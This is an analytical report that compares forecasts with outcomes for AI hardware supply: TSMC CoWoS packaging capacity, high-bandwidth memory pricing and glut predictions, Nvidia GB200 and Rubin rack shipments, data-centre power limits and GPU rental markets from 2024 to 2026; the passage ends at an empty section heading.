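In June 2025 the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES forecast that TSMC's CoWoS capacity would reach 88,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, up only 26% in a year, and that a shortage in 2026 was relatively unlikely. It reasoned, plausibly, that American export restrictions would sharply reduce sales of accelerators to China, that Nvidia's orders were weakening, and that TSMC, the American packaging company Amkor and the Chinese company SJ Semiconductor were all expanding. DIGITIMES expected world capacity for CoWoS and similar processes to grow by 48% in 2026, while shipments of high-end accelerators grew by nearly 30%. The forecast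 took into account that Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, would need more wafers.

A forecast of 26% growth to 88,000 implies capacity of about 70,000 at the end of 2025, the middle of Epoch AI's range. Again, a forecaster had current capacity about right but expected too little growth. The size of the error is uncertain because the estimates for 2026 differ and are themselves forecasts.

| Forecaster | Date forecast | Wafers a month at TSMC |
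|---|---|---|
| DIGITIMES, June 2025 | End of 2026 | 88,000 |
| Epoch AI | End of 2026 | 90,000–110,000 |
| TrendForce, June 2026 | 2026 | 120,000–140,000 |
| AsiaAI.FYI, September 2026 | End of 2026 | 130,000 |
| Chen, July 2026 | 2027 | At least 200,000 |
| AsiaAI.FYI, September 2026 | 2028 | 260,000 |

The June 2026 figure comes from TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026), which relays a Taiwanese newspaper's account of what institutional investors expected. That figure is 36% to 59% above the DIGITIMES forecast, while Epoch AI's range is 2% to 25% above the same forecast. The September figures come from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a newsletter's translation of another Taiwanese report, and Chen attributes the 2027 figure to market chatter. None of these figures is firm evidence, but they fit TSMC's statement in May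 2026 that its CoWoS capacity would grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027. At 80% a year, capacity grows about 19-fold in five years, so 200,000 wafers a month in 2027 would imply about 10,600 in 2022, which is plausible given the 13,000 to 16,000 of late 2023.

The second half of the DIGITIMES forecast, about the shortage itself, was clearly wrong. In September 2026 the same paper reported that CoWoS was still in short supply (Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). The loss of Chinese sales did not free up much packaging. Wei had told analysts in October 2025 that AI demand would grow dramatically even if the Chinese market was closed, and confirmed that growth of 40% a year or more was still achievable. On this point the supplier judged demand better than the analysts did.

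Forecasters disagreed in 2026 about whether the packaging shortage was easing. In March, Chiam and colleagues at SemiAnalysis wrote that it already was. In April, TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) still described a severe worldwide shortage of 2.5D packaging, the general name for joining dies side by side on a shared layer of wiring. TrendForce expected the shortage to "begin to ease slightly by 2027", as orders moved to other companies and TSMC expanded its CoWoS capacity by over 60%.

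Later events have fit TrendForce's view better. The investors quoted in June put the gap between supply and demand at about 20% and expected it to halve by the end of the year. Wei complained about packaging a month later. The two views are closer than they look, because a shortage can shrink for months before customers stop waiting, and Chiam and colleagues were comparing packaging with wafers, which were also scarce.

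Liu said TSMC could meet about 80% of demand in September 2023. In June 2026 TSMC had roughly six or seven times the capacity, and the gap was again about 20%. The two figures come from different people, who may have measured the gap differently, but they are the most direct support for the view that supply grew much faster than anyone forecast and that demand kept pace with it.

Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*, reported yields above 98% in May, so TSMC can no longer get much more out of its existing lines by scrapping fewer packages. Further growth has to come from more machines and floor space, or from other companies.

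### Alternatives to CoWoS

Outside packaging companies such as ASE and Amkor already offered similar processes in 2023 but were slow to expand. According to the analysts Shilov cites, a packager loses one chip when an ordinary package fails, but hundreds or thousands of dollars' worth of parts when a package with four processor dies and eight HBM stacks fails, and it does not earn enough on the good ones to cover that risk. Years of unmet demand seem to have made these companies more willing to expand. By April 2026 SPIL and Amkor were receiving orders that TSMC could not fill, and the investors quoted in June expected TSMC's partners to add 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month. DIGITIMES had expected processes similar to CoWoS to make up 28% of the world's capacity in 2026, which works out to about 31,000 wafers a month. Wei said in October 2025 that a large packaging company had broken ground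 in Arizona and would open there before TSMC's own two packaging plants.

Intel's alternative, EMIB, embeds small silicon bridges in the package's base, under the edges of neighbouring dies, so it needs no interposer beneath the whole assembly. That makes very large packages easier to build. TSMC's CoWoS-L also uses small bridges, but sets them into an interposer. DIGITIMES expected it to account for 75% of TSMC's CoWoS work by the end of 2026.

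Wei has been relaxed about Intel's progress. In TSMC (2026), the transcript of the July call, he welcomed a newer version called EMIB-T and hoped it would take over some of TSMC's load. He has a financial reason, since packaging brought in slightly over 10% of TSMC's revenue in 2025 and wafers brought in most of the rest. When Intel packages a processor that TSMC made, TSMC loses a small sale and may gain a larger one, because the customer can use more wafers. Wei had also said in April that TSMC does not "leave any business on the table", and he had an interest in presenting orders that went to Intel as overflow rather than business lost to a competitor.

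TSMC's long-term solution is CoPoS, which replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel that wastes less space at the edges. Wei said in April 2026 that the company was building a pilot line and expected production "a couple of years later". TrendForce reports that TSMC is targeting mid-2027 for pilot production, and expects full-scale production in 2028 or 2029, with Nvidia's Feynman generation as the first user. Until then, any relief must come from more CoWoS lines at TSMC and from its competitors.

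## High-bandwidth memory: the gluts forecast for 2025 and 2026

Most forecasters of packaging supply expected the shortage to end sooner than it did. For high-bandwidth memory (HBM), two banks forecast a surplus, Morgan Stanley for 2025 and Goldman Sachs for 2026. Both based their forecasts on the industry's past cycles. When memory prices rise, every maker expands at about the same time, and the new capacity often arrives when the industry no longer needs it.

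### Morgan Stanley's "Winter Looms"

In June 2024 Morgan Stanley had instead forecast that HBM supply would fall 11% short of demand in 2025 because memory makers had invested too little, and it raised its price target for SK Hynix shares to 300,000 won, according to Wallstreetcn's *Morgan Stanley* (2024). On 15 September it published "Winter Looms", which cut the target from 260,000 won to 120,000.

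Morgan Stanley now expected HBM supply to more than double in 2025, as Samsung joined SK Hynix and Micron in supplying Nvidia (KED Global's *SK Hynix shares nosedive after Morgan Stanley downgrade* (2024)). It thought demand would grow much more slowly, because growth in AI investment by ten large technology companies would drop from 52% in 2024 to 8% in 2025. Phones and PCs were selling poorly, so it also expected conventional DRAM to peak in the fourth quarter of 2024 and decline through 2026. It forecast that SK Hynix's operating margin would peak in early 2025.

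Press reports garbled the figures for the surplus. TrendForce (2024), citing the newspaper BusinessKorea, reported 250 billion gigabits of supply and 150 billion of demand in 2024. At eight gigabits to the gigabyte, that supply would be 31 billion gigabytes, about 22 times the broker Nomura's estimate for 2024. The table compares the printed figures with other estimates from that year.

| Estimate | Year given | As printed | Probable meaning, billion gigabytes |
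|---|---|---|---|
| Nomura, output and demand | 2024 | 1.4 billion gigabytes | 1.4 |
| Nomura, output and demand | 2025 | 2.8–3 billion gigabytes | 2.8–3.0 |
| Huafu Securities, demand | 2025 | 2.08 billion gigabytes | 2.1 |
| Morgan Stanley, supply | 2024 | 250 billion gigabits | 3.1 |
| Morgan Stanley, demand | 2024 | 150 billion gigabits | 1.9 |
| Shinyoung Securities, supply | 2025 | 190 billion gigabytes | 2.4 |
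| Shinyoung Securities, demand | 2025 | 220 billion gigabytes | 2.8 |

Morgan Stanley almost certainly meant a supply of 25 billion gigabits and demand of 15 billion for 2025. That supply is 2.2 times Nomura's figure for 2024, which fits the forecast that supply would more than double. The error probably came from translation, because Korean counts large numbers in units of 100 million, and 250 of those units make 25 billion, not 250 billion. Shinyoung's figures seem to contain the same mistake, and also to give gigabytes instead of gigabits. Whatever the units, Morgan Stanley expected supply to exceed demand by two thirds.

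### Replies in 2024

TrendForce's Avril Wu, who was "less pessimistic", acknowledged that DRAM prices had weakened for two quarters but expected the average price to rise in 2025 because HBM was taking capacity from conventional DRAM. Hwang Min-seong of Samsung Securities asked why Nvidia, if it expected a glut, would want Samsung as an extra supplier (Shim and Bae (2024), in *Analysts rebut Morgan Stanley's chip winter view; oversupply unlikely*).

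Nomura replied that analysts were forecasting a surplus by adding up the market shares that the three makers hoped to win in 2025, according to Wallstreetcn's *Winter is coming?* (2024). SK Hynix and Samsung each hoped for 50% and Micron for 12%, so the total of 112% looked like a 12% surplus. The same sum had come to about 105% the year before, but no surplus appeared, because packaging capacity grew faster than expected and some makers had production trouble.

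Morgan Stanley's Seoul branch sold about a million SK Hynix shares two days before the report came out, and Korean authorities opened an investigation. Brokers often sell on behalf of clients, so the sale alone shows little about the bank's motives.

### Why factory capacity overstated supply

Like Morgan Stanley, analysts at BNP Paribas forecast a glut. Two days earlier, they had cut their target for Micron's shares from $140 to $67. They expected the three makers to have capacity for 400,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2025, and customers to need only 168,000 (The Asia Business Daily's *Morgan Stanley and BNP Paribas Agree "Concerns Over HBM 'Oversupply'"* (2024)). Makers could not turn all of that capacity into memory that accelerator designers would buy.

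Yield accounts for some of the difference. Makers stack 8 or 12 DRAM dies, and one bad connection can ruin the stack. If each die in a stack of 12 joins correctly 98% of the time, 78% of the stacks work (0.98^12). If 60% of the dies were good before stacking, 47% of the wafer's memory ends up in working stacks. Industry sources put Samsung's yield on the DRAM for HBM4, the newest generation, at 50–70% in July 2025, according to TrendForce (2025).

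At a 47% yield, capacity of 400,000 wafers produces as much memory as 188,000 wafers with no defects, only 12% more than BNP Paribas thought customers needed. Low yields reduced the surplus by less than this calculation implies, since the bank presumably allowed for some losses and older products have better yields. But yields fall with each new generation, so shipments grow less than capacity, as SK Securities argued before the glut forecasts.

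Customer qualification mattered more in 2025. An accelerator designer tests each maker's HBM for months and buys none in volume until it passes. BNP Paribas's figures imply a surplus of 232,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. SK Securities expected Samsung alone to have capacity of about 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2024, more than half of that surplus. But Nvidia, which accounted for about 70% of HBM demand, had not approved Samsung's HBM3E, the main product of 2025. Samsung passed Nvidia's tests only around September 2025 and then began limited shipments, according to TrendForce's *2026 Global HBM* (2025).

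Contracts also delay the effect of any surplus on prices. Conventional DRAM prices change every quarter or even daily, but makers agree HBM volumes and prices with each customer about a year ahead. SK Hynix had almost sold out its 2025 output by May 2024, and in October it told analysts that talks on 2025 volumes and prices were nearly complete (The Asia Business Daily's *Next Year HBM Demand Exceeds Supply* (2024)). Huafu Securities reported that the first 2025 prices were 5–10% higher than in 2024. A surplus during 2025 would therefore mainly have lowered the prices agreed for 2026.

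A glut is possible even with contracts. The Asia Business Daily pointed out that makers with expensive new lines may run them before they have orders. Customers can also lose heavily by committing to supplies they turn out not to need, as Nvidia's 2022 write-downs show, and customers in that position will try to delay deliveries.

### How the 2025 forecast turned out

SK Hynix reported a record operating profit of 7.03 trillion won for the third quarter of 2024, weeks after Morgan Stanley published "Winter Looms". Morgan Stanley conceded that its short-term view of the shares had been wrong but stood by its view of the cycle's peak (The Asia Business Daily's *Morgan Stanley Admits "We Were Wrong" After Surprise Earnings* (2024)). It raised its price target only to 130,000 won.

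The forecast of an HBM surplus was wrong. In July 2025 Goldman Sachs estimated that year's HBM market at $36 billion, and its price forecasts imply an average of $13.20 per gigabyte. Together these imply sales of about 2.7 billion gigabytes, 45% more than Morgan Stanley's estimate of demand and 13% less than its estimate of supply. So Morgan Stanley overestimated supply somewhat and underestimated demand badly. By October 2025 SK Hynix had customers for all the memory it would make through 2026.

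The bank's discarded June 2024 forecast of $37 billion for the 2025 market was much more accurate. Epoch AI's figure of $31.6 billion, based on Micron's estimates, is somewhat lower but covers an earlier window. TrendForce was too optimistic in October 2024, when it forecast a market of $46.7 billion (KED Global's *SK Hynix chief says no delay in 12-layer HBM3E supply* (2024)), about 30% above Goldman's later figure.

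Morgan Stanley had a better case on Samsung's unsold capacity. At the end of 2024, the four big American chip designers left more than a third of the world's HBM to other buyers, many of them Chinese. Nvidia did not want some of the available HBM, but this did not help customers of its other suppliers or lower their contract prices.

The bank was right about conventional DRAM for a few months. The price of a standard PC memory chip fell from $2.10 in May 2024 to $2.05 in August, while the Chinese maker CXMT was expanding quickly. The industry's DRAM revenue fell 5.5% in the first quarter of 2025, although revenue reflects volumes as well as prices. The multi-year decline the bank had forecast did not happen, because conventional DRAM ran short later in 2025.

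Morgan Stanley defined the peak as the fastest year-on-year growth, and growth did slow after 2024. But SK Hynix's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 328% higher than a year earlier, so the slowdown was temporary. Its operating margin did not peak in early 2025 either, reaching about 47% in the third quarter of that year and 80% a year later.

### Goldman Sachs's "speed bump"

On 17 July 2025 Goldman Sachs cut its rating on SK Hynix from "buy" to "neutral", and the shares fell 9% in a day. Goldman lowered its estimate of the 2026 HBM market by 13%, from $51 billion to $45 billion (TrendForce's *HBM Prices Reportedly Face Double-digit Drop Risks in 2026* (2025)). The bank forecast lower prices but still expected the market to grow by 25%.

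Goldman expected supply to grow by up to 48% in 2026 and demand by 38%, and the average price to fall 10%, to $11.90 per gigabyte (Korea Times, 2025). If supply and demand were balanced in 2025, those growth rates would produce a surplus of about 7%, which another 10 percentage points of demand growth would eliminate.

Goldman also thought bargaining power was moving to Nvidia. In its base case, Samsung's deliveries to Nvidia would slip by one or two quarters. If Samsung instead delivered its 12-layer HBM3E and HBM4 in volume during 2025, prices could fall by as much as 35%. Even if Samsung failed Nvidia's tests, Nvidia could use Micron to push SK Hynix's prices down (Fan and Chen, in *SK Hynix may lose HBM crown by 2026*). Goldman added that Nvidia's Rubin would carry no more HBM than the B300.

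Other analysts disagreed mostly about the size of the fall in prices. Daishin Securities forecast a 6% drop and LS Securities 5%, with a surplus of only 3%. TrendForce expected makers to cut prices on mature products but thought the newer, more expensive HBM4 would keep the overall average price rising. In August it forecast an oversupply of HBM3E and a stable average price (TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2025)). The Swiss bank UBS thought HBM was unlikely to start becoming a commodity in 2026.

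### HBM prices in 2026

Makers appear to have discounted HBM3E in 2025, and Samsung reportedly cut the price of its 12-layer version. But in December TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix Reportedly Plan ~20% HBM3E Price Hike for 2026* (2025) relayed a Korean report that both companies had raised their 2026 prices by nearly 20%. Demand had grown because Nvidia had received permission to sell its H200 to China, and Google and others wanted more HBM for their own chips. Conventional DRAM had also become more profitable than HBM3E, and makers can use a wafer for either, so they had no reason to discount HBM.

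The table converts reported prices to dollars per gigabyte, assuming 36 gigabytes per stack. Most are press estimates of confidential contracts.

| Price | Per stack | Per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Average for all HBM in 2025, implied by Goldman's forecast | about $475 | $13.20 |
| Goldman's forecast of the average for 2026 | about $430 | $11.90 |
| SK Hynix's 12-layer HBM3E, late 2025 | about $350 | $9.70 |
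| SK Hynix's 12-layer HBM4, agreed for 2026 | about $550 | $15.30 |
| HBM3E under long-term contracts, September 2026 | $420–525 | $11.70–14.60 |
| HBM3E on the spot market, September 2026 | $2,100 | $58 |

The spot price, which was four to five times the contract price, comes from TrendForce (2026). A 20% increase on $350 gives $420, the bottom of the contract range, so the reports are at least consistent with one another. The price of HBM3E seems to have fallen well below Goldman's 2025 average by late that year, unless one of the estimates is wrong.

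Contract prices for HBM3E, the older generation, rose for 2026, contrary to what Goldman and TrendForce expected, but they may have risen from an already low level. If HBM4 made up a quarter of the gigabytes sold in 2026, the average HBM price would be between $12.60 and $14.80 per gigabyte, or from 5% below Goldman's 2025 figure to 12% above it. A small fall in the average is possible, but a fall of 10% or more looks unlikely. If prices held steady and volume grew by the 38% that Goldman expected, the market would be worth about $50 billion, close to the estimate that Goldman had abandoned.

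Goldman was right about competition. Nvidia approved all three makers' HBM4 in June 2026, according to TechSoda's *Grading 7 Semiconductor Predictions 6 Months Later* (2026), and the broker Bernstein estimated that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in HBM revenue in the third quarter. But Nvidia needed everything all three could make, so Samsung's arrival did not start a price war.

### What SK Hynix's profits show

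Goldman expected SK Hynix's operating profit to fall to 37 trillion won in 2026. The company earned 181.5 trillion won in the first nine months (권 and 박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*). Micron's operating margin reached 69% early in 2026.

HBM was not the main reason for the size of that error, because contracts had fixed most HBM prices before the shortage became severe, while conventional DRAM prices were free to rise. By June 2026 Korean media were reporting that SK Hynix had slowed its conversion of lines to HBM4 and was moving capacity to ordinary DRAM (Chiang, 2026, *DRAM price surge tests South Korean memory makers' HBM4 push*). In October its chief financial officer, Kim Woo-hyun, told analysts that the prices agreed for 2027 would significantly narrow the profitability gap between HBM and conventional DRAM (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영"*). SK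 Hynix's record profits are strong evidence against a memory downturn but weaker evidence of how much HBM earned.

Forecasters now expect a shortage and rising prices in 2027 rather than a glut. In July 2026 Goldman thought HBM prices could double in 2027. In September TrendForce raised its forecast for that year's increase in the average price to 121% and expected the shortage to last through 2027 (박 (2026), in *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토*). Accelerator designers are considering stacks of 8 layers instead of 12, to build more accelerators from the same number of memory dies. That would reduce the memory in each accelerator, and TrendForce does not expect it to reverse the price rise.

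SK Hynix says its DRAM and HBM are effectively sold out until 2029 and that customers are asking for more than twice what it can supply (董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). Signed contracts cover a little over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, and the rest of the claim depends on talks still under way. Customers padding their orders could also produce requests for double the available supply. The contracts now include deposits, which make padding expensive, but contract prices can move within an agreed range, so SK Hynix would still lose revenue in a downturn. It plans to finish the shells of new factories early and open their cleanrooms in stages, installing machines only as demand requires.

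## Nvidia's GB200 racks: shipment forecasts for 2025 and the wait for power

Forecasters underestimated packaging capacity and demand for memory, but they overestimated how many of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks would ship in 2025. In 2024, the most optimistic forecasters expected 50,000 to 80,000. Manufacturers built about 29,000 in 2025, including some of a successor model. Nvidia's sales still grew quickly, partly because customers bought the same GPUs in other servers.

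### What the rack is

The GB200 NVL72 is a cabinet with 72 Blackwell GPUs and 36 of Nvidia's Grace CPUs, spread over 18 servers. A conventional AI server has eight GPUs, and a model too large for them has to run on several servers, connected by a network much slower than the links inside each one. In the NVL72, nine switch units and thousands of copper cables give all 72 GPUs fast links to one another, so software can treat the rack as one large accelerator. TweakTown put the price at about $3 million in 2024.

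The design makes the rack hard to build, because one faulty part can hold back 72 GPUs instead of eight. If each of the 18 servers and nine switch units had a 99% chance of working when the manufacturer first tests the rack, only 76% of racks would pass (0.99^27). The rack also draws about 140 kilowatts, too much for air cooling, so it needs liquid cooling.

### The forecasts and the outcome

In January 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Analysts halve Nvidia Blackwell cabinet shipment forecasts for 2025* relayed a DIGITIMES report in which unnamed analysts cut their forecast from 50,000–80,000 racks to 25,000–35,000. The figures very probably came from a 13 January note by Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst at Tianfeng Securities. The note gave the same two ranges, according to the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網, and described the higher one as the market's most optimistic expectation in 2024.

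In September 2024, Morgan Stanley forecast annual shipments of 60,000 to 70,000 GB200 racks. In February 2025, HSBC cut its forecast for Nvidia's fiscal year ending in January 2026 from 35,000 to 30,000, Wccftech reported. Taiwan's *Commercial Times* published an estimate of 15,000, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen GB300 AI server mass production might not happen until 2026*.

Morgan Stanley's *GB200/300 NVL72 Racks in April 2026* (Kao, Shih and Yen, 2026) gives the best later estimate of the 2025 total, about 29,000 racks including the newer GB300 model. The bank's estimate the previous December was 27,300, according to Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA GB200/300 NVL72 rack monthly shipment statistics, expected to triple next year?* (2025).

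| Date | Forecaster | Racks | Forecast ÷ 29,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Morgan Stanley | 60,000–70,000 | 2.1–2.4 |
| 2024 | Most optimistic, according to Kuo | 50,000–80,000 | 1.7–2.8 |
| January 2025 | Kuo | 25,000–35,000 | 0.9–1.2 |
| February 2025 | HSBC | 30,000 | 1.0 |
| First half of 2025 | *Commercial Times* | 15,000 | 0.5 |

Morgan Stanley's first forecast may have missed by less than the table suggests, because the bank may have counted half-size racks as whole ones. Nvidia also planned a half-size rack, the NVL36, which Wallstreetcn described as increasingly popular. If all 60,000 to 70,000 racks in the forecast were half-size, they would hold as many GPUs as 30,000 to 35,000 full racks. However, the assumed price of $2–3 million each suggests that many were full-size.

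The number of racks built in 2025 fell within Kuo's range, but partly by luck. Kuo was forecasting only GB200 racks and expected volume shipments of the GB300 to start in the first half of 2026, but the GB300 came sooner. Epoch AI estimates that 37% of the Blackwell GPUs sold by October 2025 were B300s, the chip in the GB300. If the racks built in 2025 had the same mix, only about 18,000 were GB200s, well below Kuo's range.

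### Why the racks were late

According to Wallstreetcn's *Tianfeng Securities Guo Mingqi* (2025), Kuo thought the main problem was that Nvidia had allowed too little time. A standard server upgrade takes 1 to 1.5 years from the start of the project to volume shipments, and a new platform takes 1.5 to 2 years. Nvidia started the GB200 NVL72 in the last quarter of 2023 and first aimed for mass production in September 2024, at most a year later. By Kuo's estimates, the earliest reasonable date was the second quarter of 2025.

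| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2023 | Nvidia starts the project |
| September 2024 | The first target for mass production passes |
| Late October 2024 | Production of redesigned Blackwell chips reportedly begins |
| December 2024 | The second target passes; TrendForce moves its forecast of peak shipments to the second and third quarters of 2025 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Volume shipments begin |
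| July 2025 | Deliveries of GB300 racks have just begun |
| July and August 2025 | The switch to the GB300 slows growth |
| November 2025 | Manufacturers build about 5,500 racks in a month |

Part of the delay came from Blackwell's CoWoS-L package, which warped because its materials expanded by different amounts when heated. TechPowerUp reported that Nvidia changed the chip's metal layers and connection points and commissioned a new photomask, the template for printing a chip's circuits. A company spokesperson described the changes as a normal part of development. TSMC was also converting older packaging lines to CoWoS-L, and SemiAnalysis expected the supply of Blackwell chips to fall short of Nvidia's needs.

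By December 2024 the main problem had moved from the chip to the rack. TrendForce found that GPU production was going largely as expected, while suppliers of other components were still adjusting. Racks were reportedly overheating. The *Commercial Times* reported that poor yields forced customers to help with testing, and that systems often crashed.

Tom's Hardware suggested that weak demand might explain the lower forecasts, because customers might not want to rewrite software for Arm-based processors like Grace, or might be waiting for the GB300. Kuo blamed supply, and later production supports him, since customers would not have kept taking more racks if they did not want them. Tu and Chen reported in *With GB300 on track and no Cordelia detours* that volume shipments began in the second quarter of 2025. Growth paused in July and August while manufacturers changed models, according to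 Lee and Hsiao in *Nvidia's server rack transition delays revenue growth*. Output then rose 29% in November alone, and Kao and colleagues estimated it at 8,300 racks in April 2026.

### Fewer racks but more GPUs

A customer who could not get a rack could often buy Blackwell GPUs in conventional eight-GPU servers. SemiAnalysis had expected Nvidia to cancel nearly all of those servers and save its scarce chips for racks. Instead, shipments of both the servers and the racks rose from the second quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce's *Blackwell to Account for Over 80% of NVIDIA's High-End GPU Shipments* (2025). When HSBC cut its rack forecast, it expected extra sales of B200 GPUs to make up the difference and kept its forecast of Nvidia's revenue above other analysts' average.

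Nvidia's Blackwell revenue was $11 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025, more than twice the $5 billion HSBC expected, although volume shipments of the GB200 rack were still months away. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $33,000 to $42,000 per GPU, $11 billion buys 260,000 to 330,000 GPUs, enough for 3,600 to 4,600 racks. Nvidia's revenue from AI computing products was $111.0 billion in the nine months to October 2025, more than the $102.3 billion in the whole previous fiscal year.

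Nvidia also shipped more GPUs than the racks could hold. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, said the company had shipped the equivalent of 3 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, excluding China. The 29,000 racks built by the end of December needed only 2.1 million, so at least 900,000 GPUs were in other servers or waiting for assembly. If Epoch AI's estimate of 2.54 million GPUs is right, the gap shrinks to about 450,000.

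Assembly delays probably don't explain the whole gap. At April's rate of about 600,000 GPUs a month, manufacturers would have needed until mid-February to build 900,000 leftover GPUs into racks, more than three months after Nvidia shipped the last of them. But Epoch AI considers the NVL72 by far the most popular form of Blackwell. If that is right, either Morgan Stanley undercounted the racks or many GPUs spent months with the manufacturers.

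### Chips that could not be plugged in

GPUs that Nvidia has sold may sit unused for lack of power. On the BG2 podcast in late 2025, the host asked Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, about Huang's claim that a surplus of computing power was impossible in the next two to three years. Nadella replied that Microsoft's biggest problem was electricity and building fast enough close to it, rather than a surplus. Without that, he said, a company could have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", and Tom's Hardware reported him saying that Microsoft had this problem at the time. Techzine reported that Microsoft lacked data-centre buildings with enough power and water.

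The remark is good evidence that one of the largest buyers had chips it could not use, but Nadella did not say how many. TSMC's managers, however, said in January 2026 that wafers were the main bottleneck. Both statements can be true if some buyers have spare power and others have spare chips. Idle chips did not lead customers as a whole to cut their orders, and Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was 110% higher than a year earlier.

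The racks made the power problem worse. According to Bajarin, one forecast in July 2024 was that data centres would average 40 kilowatts per rack by 2030. GB200 and GB300 racks use 120 to 142 kilowatts, though they are the most demanding systems rather than typical ones. A hall designed for 40 kilowatts per rack can power them in only about a third of its rack spaces, and it may need new pipes for liquid cooling.

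The 29,000 racks built in 2025 use 120 to 142 kilowatts each, so together they need 3.5 to 4.1 gigawatts, not counting the power to cool the buildings. The 50,000 to 80,000 racks in the optimistic forecasts would have needed 6 to 11 gigawatts. Even if manufacturers had built that many, customers would probably have struggled to switch them all on in 2025.

Chip sellers have started to help finance data centres. OpenAI will lease data centres at a campus in Ohio with 8 gigawatts of computing equipment, all of it supplied by Nvidia. Nvidia has guaranteed part of the project's future value, with its payments capped at $105 billion, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA's AI Rack Transition Accelerates* (2026). Google has guaranteed $44 billion of lease payments for data centres that Anthropic uses. TrendForce interprets these deals as a way to secure future customers. They also suggest that Nvidia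 and Google expect the financing of sites to limit their sales, since customers need a data centre before they can use the racks.

### How long installation takes

The *Commercial Times* reported that installing an early GB200 system took 5 to 7 working days. If one team spends six days on each rack, 20 teams need 300 working days to install 1,000 racks, which hold 72,000 GPUs. Later racks may be quicker to install as engineers gain experience.

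Counts of "shipped" racks include hardware too early. Morgan Stanley's total includes servers that Wistron has finished but nobody has yet mounted and tested in a rack, so Kao and colleagues warn that deliveries to customers were probably lower. Nvidia's revenue includes hardware even earlier, because it can cover GPUs that manufacturers have not yet built into a server.

None of these sources measures the share of delivered hardware that stood idle. Estimating it would require the number of GPUs in working data centres, which chip sales and rack counts do not provide. The 900,000 GPUs that were not in the racks include many that were running in other servers, so that figure is not an estimate of idle hardware.

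### The Rubin racks of 2026

Nvidia's Rubin racks also hold 72 GPUs. In January 2026 TrendForce forecast that the GB300 would account for 70–80% of AI server racks that year and that Rubin would grow gradually after the third quarter (Kao, 2026, *Nvidia Corp's GB300 platform to lead AI servers for this year*, *Taipei Times*). In June suppliers dismissed doubts about Rubin and expected Nvidia's server shipments to pick up from the third quarter (Lee, 2026, *Supply chain dismisses Vera Rubin doubts, sees ramp from 3Q26*).

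Rubin has kept closer to its schedule than the GB200 did. On 17 November Nvidia announced that the Rubin rack had shipped. Rubin brought in $20 billion in the quarter to October (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*), nearly twice Blackwell's $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025. But TrendForce expects Rubin systems to cost about twice as much as the GB300, for which Epoch AI cites prices of $3–4 million. At $6–8 million each, $20 billion would buy only 2,500 to 3,300 racks.

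Some deliveries are nevertheless slipping. In November Nomura cut its 2026 forecast for Rubin chips by 19%, from 2.02 million to 1.63 million, citing poor HBM4 yields, tight packaging capacity at TSMC and the difficulty of cooling denser racks (EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion* (2026)). The 390,000 chips it removed would fill about 5,400 racks, but Nomura lowered its forecast for all NVL72 racks by only 2,000, to 60,000. It seems to expect Blackwell racks to replace many of the delayed Rubin racks. It also raised its 2027 rack forecast from 66,000 to 75,000, so the two-year total went up.

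Morgan Stanley expected 70,000 to 80,000 racks in 2026, compared with 60,000 in the other forecast, but the two probably don't measure the same thing. If Morgan Stanley's figure of 8,300 for April is right, a total of 60,000 would mean an average of only 4,700 in the other eleven months, fewer than in November 2025. Morgan Stanley counts unassembled servers as racks, which may explain some of the difference.

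Forecasts for 2027 are further apart. TrendForce expects NVL72 shipments to grow by more than 50%, while Nomura's figures imply 25%. Nomura's forecast relies heavily on SpaceX and smaller cloud companies, which it expects to buy 55–60% of Nvidia's racks. According to *受零部件缺货影响，野村下调Rubin出货目标19%* (杨, 2026), whether their plans become orders depends on buildings, electricity and financing. Nvidia's later, denser Kyber rack may bring new assembly problems. In July Nvidia denied a report that its production would be late, and suppliers told Tu (*Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*, 2026) that a delay was unlikely to change Nvidia's plans for its chips.

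## The rental market: forecasts of surplus computing power from 2024 to 2026

Companies that cannot buy accelerators, or have nowhere to run them, can rent them instead, so rents are a fairly direct measure of whether computing power is scarce. Rents fell for most of 2024 and 2025, and many observers concluded that the industry had built too much. By March 2026, a one-year rental of an H100 cost as much as it had two years earlier, and few were available.

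### Hourly, reserved and multi-year rental

Providers quote rents in dollars per GPU per hour. They include hyperscalers (the few companies that run the largest clouds) and "neoclouds" (smaller companies, such as CoreWeave and Lambda, that mainly rent out GPUs). SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) divides the market by contract length.

Customers who rent by the hour can choose on-demand GPUs, which they keep as long as they like, or cheaper spot GPUs, which the provider can take back. Providers usually keep the on-demand price fixed for months and change it only when nearly all their GPUs are taken or too many are idle. The share of GPUs in use therefore tracks daily demand better than that price does.

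Reserved contracts run from three months to about three years. Buyer and seller negotiate them privately, and the buyer typically pays 25% in advance. SemiAnalysis considers the one-year contract the most sensitive sign of a shortage, because start-ups compete for these contracts with large buyers who need a little more computing power than they already have.

AI laboratories sign most of the four- and five-year contracts. One such deal can cover 50 to 100 megawatts, or about 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs. The neocloud uses the signed contract to borrow money for the hardware.

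### What a price index misses

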